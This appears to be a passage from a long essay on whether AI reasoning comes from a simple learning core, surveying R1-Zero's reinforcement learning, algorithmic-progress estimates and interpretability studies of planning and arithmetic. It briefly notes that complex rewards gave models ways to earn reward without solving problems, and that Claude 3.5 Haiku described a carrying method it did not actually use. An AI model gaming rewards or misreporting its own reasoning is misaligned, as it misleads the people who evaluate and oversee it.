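On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. It reached 86.7 per cent when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives 71.0 per cent, the figure in the first version of DeepSeek's paper, instead of 77.9.) The model also wrote much longer responses. It began to check its work, try alternatives and write "wait" before revising its reasoning, although nobody had rewarded these habits directly.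 Accuracy and length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length, so part of the improvement came from allowing longer responses.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) reports successful training with an even simpler rule, which gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Its preliminary experiments suggested that more complicated rewards were unnecessary and gave the model more ways to earn reward without solving the problem.

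R1-Zero, however, mixed English and Chinese in the same response and did less well at writing and open-ended questions. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek therefore added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, networks trained to judge helpfulness and safety, and a reward for staying in one language. The language reward made the model slightly worse at solving problems. Much of this extra complexity made R1 more useful and more pleasant to read. The simple rule had already produced most of R1's skill at problems with checkable answers.

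### New reasoning or existing ability

R1-Zero is weaker evidence for a simple core than AlphaZero, which started with random parameters and no human games. R1-Zero started from a base model already trained on trillions of tokens, including a great deal of mathematics. DeepSeek has acknowledged that some of the web pages in the training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the source of the problems used in the reinforcement learning is unknown. In 2025, Zichen Liu and colleagues found that the base model sometimes stopped to correct itself before any of that reinforcement learning.

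The reward rule can't work unless the model already has some ability, because without an occasional success there is nothing to reinforce. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in 16 tries is 1 − (1 − p)^16. This is about 15 per cent when p is one in a hundred, but only about one in 60 million when p is one in a billion.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that this training mostly makes existing ability more reliable. It compared models before and after training, giving them many tries at each problem. The trained models did better when only one try was counted, but over a large number of tries the base models caught up and often solved more of the problems. The paper concludes that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning, and that training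 often narrowed the range of problems a model could solve.

Training can raise a model's average score while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10 per cent of the time. After training, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. With one try at each, its average score has risen from 10 to 45 per cent. With fifty tries at each, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only one.

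Other experiments suggest that models sometimes learn very little from the reward. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) mentions a finding that random or even incorrect rewards can work as well as correct ones for some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math. A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so the training must be bringing out something the model already had. But the effect largely disappeared in other model families, so we can't assume it explains R1-Zero.

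The test with many tries also has problems. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 63 per cent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in a thousand tries. Saying that a base model could already produce a line of reasoning isn't very informative either, because the model gives some probability to every possible text, much as the prover that lists all texts will eventually print every proof. Making a one-in-a-thousand success reliable can turn a useless method into a useful one, as a heuristic does for a search.

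Later work suggests that the base model isn't a fixed limit. In May 2025, researchers at NVIDIA reported that after much longer reinforcement learning, a small model could solve some kinds of puzzle that its base model failed however many times it tried. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that controlling the order in which a model is given problems, known as a curriculum, can also take it beyond its base model. This is plausible given the formula above, because practice on easier problems could raise the chance of solving a hard one from one in a billion to one in a hundred, which is often enough for the model to learn from the reward.

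This evidence suggests that the early reasoning models drew heavily on methods learned from human writing, and that reinforcement learning taught them when to use these methods and how to combine them. If so, the short reward rule doesn't account for their reasoning by itself, because some of the methods they use are human inventions, like Heyes's cognitive gadgets.

### Which innovations mattered

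The history of training programs is another test of the simple-core view. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods reduced the computation needed to train a language model to a given level by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Efficient learning would look simpler if this reduction came from one or two ideas than if it came from many unrelated tricks.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed innovations from a small transformer and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most innovations had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the innovations they tested, including the switch to the transformer itself, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 at this small scale. Multiplying the separate reductions would have given 21.7, so some of the innovations seem to solve the same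 problems.

They then trained networks of different sizes to see whether the savings grew with scale. For most innovations they didn't. The exception was the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. The LSTM is an older network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary, while the transformer uses attention instead. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach one level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one.

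We can see why from the way error falls with computation C. If the part of the error that training can remove shrinks in proportion to C^(−a) for the LSTM and C^(−b) for the transformer, the saving grows in proportion to

C^(1 − a/b)

If a were two thirds of b, for example, increasing computation a thousandfold would make the saving ten times as large, even without any new idea.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the scale of 2023 models and added a correction that developers adopted in 2022. Until then, many had followed advice to increase a model's parameters faster than its training data, but increasing both at the same rate turned out to work better.

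| Change | Reduction in computation | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Smaller changes together | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All changes | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

The shares are measured on a logarithmic scale because the savings multiply. The total leaves a factor of 6.5 in the earlier estimate unexplained. This factor could come from better data, many small innovations that the study didn't cover, or errors in the trends.

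These errors could be large. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the experiments with LSTMs used less than 10^17 operations, so applying their results to the largest models means extrapolating by five or more powers of ten. It cites an earlier version of the study, which extrapolated further and gave a total of over 20,000. Nevertheless, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as settled that progress has favoured large scales. Other estimates, including the main one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), assume that an innovation saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, so they would record the transformer's growing advantage as a series of new improvements.

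Some researchers attribute most algorithmic progress to better data. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) tested the claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by combining model designs and public collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, developers were training a separate program to predict which pages would improve a model.

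This result doesn't contradict the one about transformers, because every design in this comparison was already a transformer and Gundlach and colleagues didn't test changes in data. Patel and Han also warn that small models may benefit more than large ones from careful data selection, and that many design improvements mattered because they let developers train larger models without training breaking down. Combining the 2025 text with the 2025 design gave only about a 15-fold saving, not the 44-fold saving we would get by multiplying 12 by 3.7, so the gains overlap, as they did with the smaller innovations.

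In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes examines why training a model like GPT-2 became cheaper. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, and by 2026 Karpathy could train a model of similar ability for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes, who stresses that he is no expert on training language models, suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, fitting the program to the hardware for 2.5, and better data for 8. He thinks the history favours the view that researchers quickly get close to the best they can do with a given approach, rather than needing thousands of small discoveries.

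The concentration of progress in the transformer is encouraging for the simple-core view, but the number of innovations is a crude measure of conceptual simplicity. Fifty-five unrelated improvements of 20 per cent each would also multiply to about a 22,000-fold gain, and fifty-five short ideas would still fit in a textbook. The transformer counts as one innovation but combines several parts that took years to develop. Researchers also usually test new ideas on small models first, so they may have discarded some that would have helped only at a larger scale.

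Gains from better data show that the learning procedure learns more from good examples, not that the procedure is complicated. They are stronger evidence for Lenat and Feigenbaum's claim that ability comes mainly from knowledge than for the many-mechanisms view. A simple filter can find some good examples automatically, but when experts write them by hand, their work contains part of the complexity that the training program leaves out.

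## What trained networks compute when they infer and plan

A short training program could produce a capable network that contains a compact procedure, such as "start at the goal and step backward, one link at a time", which works on every problem of its kind. Or the network might contain thousands of narrow shortcuts that each suit a few problems and together cover most of the cases it is given. Test scores alone are often not enough to tell which kind of network it is. For example, a pupil who can carry digits and a pupil who has memorised every sum up to 100 give the same answers until someone asks for a larger sum.

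### Reading and changing a network's activity

For every token in its input, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, and each layer adds something to that list:

x(ℓ) = x(ℓ − 1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the list after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is what the layer's attention heads copy in from other tokens, and m(ℓ) is what its neurons add by processing the token's own list. These numbers are the network's activity, and they change with every input, while the parameters stay fixed after training.

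Researchers can read a quantity from a network's activity with a probe, a small separate program that they train to guess it. For example, after a network processes a series of turns, a probe might use the network's activity to guess which street corner a taxi has reached. If the probe guesses well on new routes, the activity contains information about the taxi's location, but the network may not use it.

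To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activity and see whether the behaviour follows. They can remove part of it by setting it to zero or to its average, replace it with activity from another input, or push it in a direction that stands for something else. They can also remove everything except a proposed mechanism and measure how much of the performance is left:

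share explained = (score with only the mechanism − score with nothing) / (full score − score with nothing)

If a network scores 1 when complete, 0.2 with everything averaged out, and 0.6 with everything but the mechanism averaged out, the mechanism accounts for half of the gain from 0.2 to 1.

### Climbing a tree

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) gives one of the clearest examples of a compact procedure, in a tiny network trained only to find paths through trees. The network had six layers and 1.2 million parameters. It was given the links in a tree with 16 nodes, the tree's root and a goal, and had to output the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it gave the complete correct path for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new ones.

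Suppose the root is 4, the goal is 9, and the links include 4→7, 7→2 and 2→9. The first layer attaches each node to its parent, and the network copies the goal to the position where the next answer will appear. The second layer looks up 9 and finds its parent, 2. The third layer finds 2's parent, 7, and the fourth finds 7's parent, 4. Since the path starts at 4, the next node must be 7. The provers that work backward from a theorem use a similar procedure, but this network learned it in training.

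To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a layer's attention output with its output for a different tree that had the same node at the same distance above the goal. If that node is all the layer contributes, the swap should make no difference. The network kept close to 100 per cent of its performance on paths of up to five steps, one step for each layer after the first.

For longer paths, the network runs the same procedure from several other nodes at once. It stores the resulting pieces at input positions whose contents it no longer uses, then joins pieces that overlap. Replacing the stored pieces had almost no effect on short paths but a large effect on long ones. If this general procedure fails, even this small network has a shortcut. It favours nodes that have further branches over dead ends, a guess that often works.

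The task was artificial, and the input format made it easier by using one token for a node when it started a link and a different token when it ended one. Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only inputs that listed the links from the bottom of the tree upward, and they didn't claim to have shown that transformers can reason in general.

The five-step limit applies only when the network has to answer at once. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer that finds such paths by writing one node at a time. At each step, its attention picks out the parent of the node it has just written. To give the path from root to goal, it works back from the goal and then reverses the result. A language model that writes out its reasoning can likewise take more steps than it has layers.

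But training can fail to find a short procedure even when one exists. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) tested small transformers on whether one node in a graph can be reached from another. With the right training examples, they learned to compute the set of reachable nodes for every node at once, expanding these sets at each layer. If each layer doubled the distance covered, six layers would be enough for paths of 64 steps. But on larger graphs, the transformers had trouble learning to search. Neither adding parameters nor letting them write out the search solved the problem.

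The paper took this as evidence that larger models wouldn't become robust at search. Since then, language models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro have matched specialised planners on some difficult problems. But these models were also trained on far more varied data and rewarded for correct answers, so their success doesn't show that size alone was enough.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

A language model learns from text on all kinds of subjects, so researchers can't expect its procedures to be as neatly laid out. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

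Individual neurons in such a model often respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a substitute for the model's neurons out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas or rhyming. They traced which features activated which others, then tested these links by changing activity in the original model.

In one test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The tracing showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", so the model wasn't just remembering a similar sentence. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas ones and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers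 replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence of two-step inference, because the model used the intermediate conclusion to reach its answer. But it used a direct shortcut alongside the two steps. The two steps depend on stored facts about Dallas and Texas, so the general part might be the way the model combines facts.

Some of the model's mechanisms worked across languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found many of the same features active in all three. They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model gave a suitable synonym in each language, though the new features had to be six times as strong as normal.

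These examples are selected successes. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The examples show that such mechanisms exist, but not how common they are.

### Addition without carrying

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that language models do simple sums with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a compact procedure like the one children learn. It studied four models and described Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, in most detail.

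They gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced parts of the models' activity with activity from other problems to see which parts mattered. A small set of components accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance by the measure above. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent of the total, were enough.

Most of these neurons followed a narrow rule. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it gave a little support to every answer in that range. Others responded to even numbers or to particular remainders. The correct answer, 158, receives the most support because it fits many of these rules, though no single rule is enough to determine it. Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule.

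Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on problems that fitted the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. Accuracy on other problems fell less. The model still solved many of the affected problems because several rules support each answer. The problems it got wrong matched slightly more rules than those it got right, but together those rules gave the right answer too little support.

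Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that such rules had replaced an earlier method in Pythia-6.9B, or that a later method replaced them. They compared copies of the model that its developers had published from different stages of training. The rules accumulated gradually, and even in the earliest copy that could do arithmetic well, removing 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

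Two features of the study may have made arithmetic look less orderly than it is. The researchers defined the types of rule themselves, so they could have missed a pattern that people don't easily recognise. Llama3-8B also treats every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so its input doesn't contain the separate digits that the method taught in schools uses.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar but tidier mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, it used one set of features to estimate that the sum was near 92 and another to work out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Only 95 ends in 5 and is within five of 92. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of carrying the 1. Its explanation came from what it had learned about explanations, so researchers need to examine a model's internal computation rather than rely on its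 own account.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In one citation, the volume number of a journal ended in 6 and the year before its first volume ended in 9, so the year of publication had to end in 5. Replacing this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the model's prediction from 1995 to 1998. The model can therefore use one memorised entry in an addition table for many purposes, even if the table is a list of separate facts.

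Small networks trained only on arithmetic can learn something much closer to a single method. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small transformer that had learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. It represented each number as an angle and added the angles, using the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

On a twelve-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2, because turning the hand nine hours from 12 and then five more leaves it at 2. The same rule works for every pair of numbers. In 2024, Tianyi Zhou and colleagues found related wave-like patterns in large language models doing ordinary addition, but Nikankin and colleagues think these patterns are only part of a more complicated mechanism.

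The arithmetic results favour the many-mechanisms view, though less strongly than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. The network uses many rules but combines them simply. Each rule adds support to the answers it fits, and the network gives the answer with the most support. The long list of rules fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that networks get worse at arithmetic when researchers remove their memorised material.

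### A plan drawn on the board

Networks that play Sokoban provide a stronger example of a compact procedure, in this case for planning. The player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. The general problem is PSPACE-complete. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind trained a network to play by trial and error, without giving it a search procedure or a model of the game. It solved more puzzles when they gave it extra time before the first move, which suggested that it was planning.

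Later studies looked for the plan itself. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used the network's activity to predict its actions about 50 steps ahead. The network also paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to follow the plan as it formed, a process that resembled a search from both ends. That study also examined networks of other designs and a small version of Pacman.

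In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of the method from the network's parameters. The network keeps 96 grids of numbers, each with one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means a box or the player will move in a particular direction from there. If a box has to go two squares down and then two squares right, a "down" grid has high numbers on the first two squares of its path, and a "right" grid has high numbers on the next two.

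The network builds its plan in four ways.

1. It marks a few squares next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these marks one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and prefers straight lines to turns.
3. When a path runs into a wall, a negative value spreads back along it and erases it, so that another path can take its place.
4. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

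The network tends to choose the shorter path without ever comparing path lengths, because the shorter path usually connects a box with a target first.

To test whether the 59 grids hold the plan, the researchers erased what the grids had carried over from earlier steps. The share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for erasing the other 37 grids. Changing the grids for box movements changed the network's action in 86 per cent of cases. The researchers found the same main mechanisms in four other networks they had trained from different random starting points.

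They used their understanding of the network to extend what it could do. It had trained only on 10×10 boards, but when they multiplied its path-extending parameters by 1.4, it kept longer plans stable and solved a 40×40 level.

This is some of the best evidence that a simple training rule can produce a compact planning procedure. But Taufeeque and colleagues call their account partial, and they couldn't interpret 21 of the grids. The network's design also helped, because it applies the same small calculation repeatedly to every square of the board, so a rule for extending a path by one square only has to be learned once. A network without this structure might have learned many separate rules for different parts of the board.

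### Looking ahead in chess and verse

Like AlphaZero, the chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with a search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues investigated whether the network looks ahead when it chooses a move without the search. According to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), the network has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token.

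The researchers chose puzzles with one best line of play that is hard to find without considering later moves. A follow-up study, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), counts 23,601 such puzzles that the network solved. Changing the network's activity on squares where pieces would land later in the line had an unusually large effect on its choice of first move. Certain attention heads carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's square.

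*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) shows that the network considers future moves along one line. The paper notes that this does not establish that the network compares several lines, which is what people usually mean by search. It also does not explain exactly how the look-ahead works or how it combines with rules of thumb in ordinary positions.

The follow-up examined whether the network's look-ahead fails on puzzles that the network "forgets" or is overridden by something else, and concluded that learned preferences override it. A network can therefore contain something like a planning procedure that doesn't always determine what the network does. This makes the contrast between a compact procedure and a bag of shortcuts less sharp, because the same network can have both, and they can lead to different answers.

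A language model can also look ahead when it writes rhyming verse. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the first word of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and the line ended in "rabbit". The "rabbit" features also helped produce the earlier word "like", which set up a comparison with a starving rabbit. Suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to write a different line that ended in "habit".

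Lindsey and colleagues then inserted other planned words into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases, often rewriting the whole line to fit. In the couplet about the rabbit, the change worked only at the line break, which suggests that the model plans at that point. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their method missed some of its plans.

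Choosing a final word and writing towards it is planning by the definition used here, because the model selects a goal and then finds steps that lead to it. But the plan covers only one line, and the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the same mechanism to rearrange blocks or plan a journey.

### Two opinions of one taxi network

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) seemed to show that a network can navigate well even when its implicit map is badly muddled. In this study of taxi routes, Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of turns through Manhattan, such as "north, north-east, east", without showing them a map. They trained some on shortest routes, some on slightly imperfect ones, and some on random ones. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new journeys, and nearly every turn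 it suggested was legal.

Legal turns are weak evidence that a network has a good map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which the players keep dropping discs until all seven columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions without keeping track of the discs.

They therefore used a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination, the network should allow the same continuations after both. The network trained on shortest routes scored only 0.10 out of 1 on this test, and even the one trained on random wandering scored 0.50. The map they reconstructed from the random-wandering network's routes contained streets that ran in impossible directions or crossed over others. Correct routes with errors added at the network's error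 rate produced a much better map, so occasional errors didn't seem to explain the result.

The weakness showed when the researchers forced the networks to take detours. Without detours, 99 per cent of the shortest-route network's routes were valid. This fell to 66 per cent when the researchers replaced 1 per cent of its turns with the legal turn it rated lowest, and to 6 per cent when they replaced 10 per cent. The random-wandering network did much better, with 93 per cent of its routes valid even when they replaced half of its turns.

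Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the random-wandering network and reached a different conclusion. They could identify the taxi's current position from this activity at least nine times out of ten for 99.6 per cent of the intersections they observed. They also showed that the network uses this information. In 200 test scenes, they changed the encoded position to another corner next to the destination, and the network chose the correct turn for the new corner in 93 per cent of cases. It never chose that turn without the change, and did so in only 8 per cent of cases when they used random corners.

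The network also encoded the direction of the destination. When the researchers fixed the encoded direction to north, the taxi went north. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

The network produced these strange routes despite having a good map because it stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity. When the signal for the taxi's real position is weak, the pattern for a different corner can become stronger, and the network may output a turn that is legal only there. This happened mostly on long journeys unlike those in training. Training rides typically started nine moves from their destination, but the journeys used to reconstruct the map were typically 32 moves long. Many mix-ups did no harm, because corners with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns.

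Beckmann and colleagues then strengthened the signal for the correct corner after every move. The share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the score on the stricter test rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports their explanation, but some failures remain unexplained.

Their defence doesn't extend to the other networks, as their own comparison shows.

| Training routes | Intersections reliably identified | Streets recovered | Detour journeys completed |
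|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Slightly imperfect | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random wandering | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The first column is a demanding measure, since a probe by Vafa and colleagues found the current position in 91 per cent of examples for the shortest-route network. Even so, the network that gave the best directions seems to have had the least accurate model of the city as a whole. It was trained to reproduce efficient routes, which it could do without learning what happens when a taxi leaves them. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion still seems right for that network, but not for the one whose map they drew.

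The random-wandering network comes closer to the simple-core view, because it combines a large store of knowledge (the map) with a few general mechanisms for using it. But according to Beckmann and colleagues, it picks legal turns that lead in the general direction of the destination, rather than comparing complete routes.

### A workspace for many tasks

If large language models have a general core, we would expect them to use some of the same machinery for very different tasks. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a candidate for this shared machinery in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The paper identifies a set of internal representations that the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. Anthropic calls this set the J-space.

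The model can use a representation in the J-space for many purposes. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. These representations are weaker than many others in the network, but changing them changes how the model performs on such tasks. When the researchers prevented the model from using the J-space, it still held normal conversations but lost its more demanding abilities. Fluent speech, grammar and the recall of simple facts mostly don't depend on the J-space.

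The idea comes from a theory of the human brain where many specialised processes work outside awareness and share selected information through a common workspace. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who have long championed this theory, note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the J-space lies within a band of the model's middle layers. Their commentary followed several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, during which Anthropic revised its report, partly in response to their questions. This scrutiny is useful, but they did not independently replicate the results, and Anthropic was studying its own model.

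A shared workspace would explain how a model can combine abilities it learned separately. In the Dallas question, for example, one step produces "Texas" and another uses it. But a workspace stores intermediate results without determining what the model does with them. Many different mechanisms could read from it and write to it, as many programs share a computer's memory. The finding therefore supports a limited kind of common core, and it is compatible with Minsky's large society of specialised processes.

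### Do compact procedures need small networks?

A network doesn't seem to need to be small for its main mechanisms to have a fairly short description. The Manhattan network trained on random walks has such a description, even though it has about 1.5 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as the network that climbs trees. A smaller version with the same kind of training made fewer mistakes. Having a single task may matter more than size, since every nearly complete procedure that researchers have described so far comes from a network trained for one kind of problem with fixed rules.

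Researchers have found some mechanisms for inference and planning in general-purpose language models, such as a two-step inference, a planned rhyme, an addition feature with many uses and a shared workspace. These findings show that the models do more than recall memorised answers, and that compact mechanisms aren't confined to networks trained for a specific task. But nobody has found a single procedure that a language model uses for inference or planning in general, and the best available account of how language models do arithmetic is a long list of rules.

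This absence is weaker evidence for the many-mechanisms view than it may appear. Researchers can examine nearly every part of a tiny network, but their tools explain only some of what a large one does. They also most easily recognise procedures they already know, such as working backward from a goal, so a general procedure in an unfamiliar form could look to them like thousands of unrelated rules.

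Most of the detailed studies examine how a network produces its next token or move. Newer language models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so part of their procedure may lie in how they use the text they have already written. A network could rely on narrow shortcuts at each step and still carry out a general search over thousands of steps, just as a person who has memorised the addition table can add numbers of any length.
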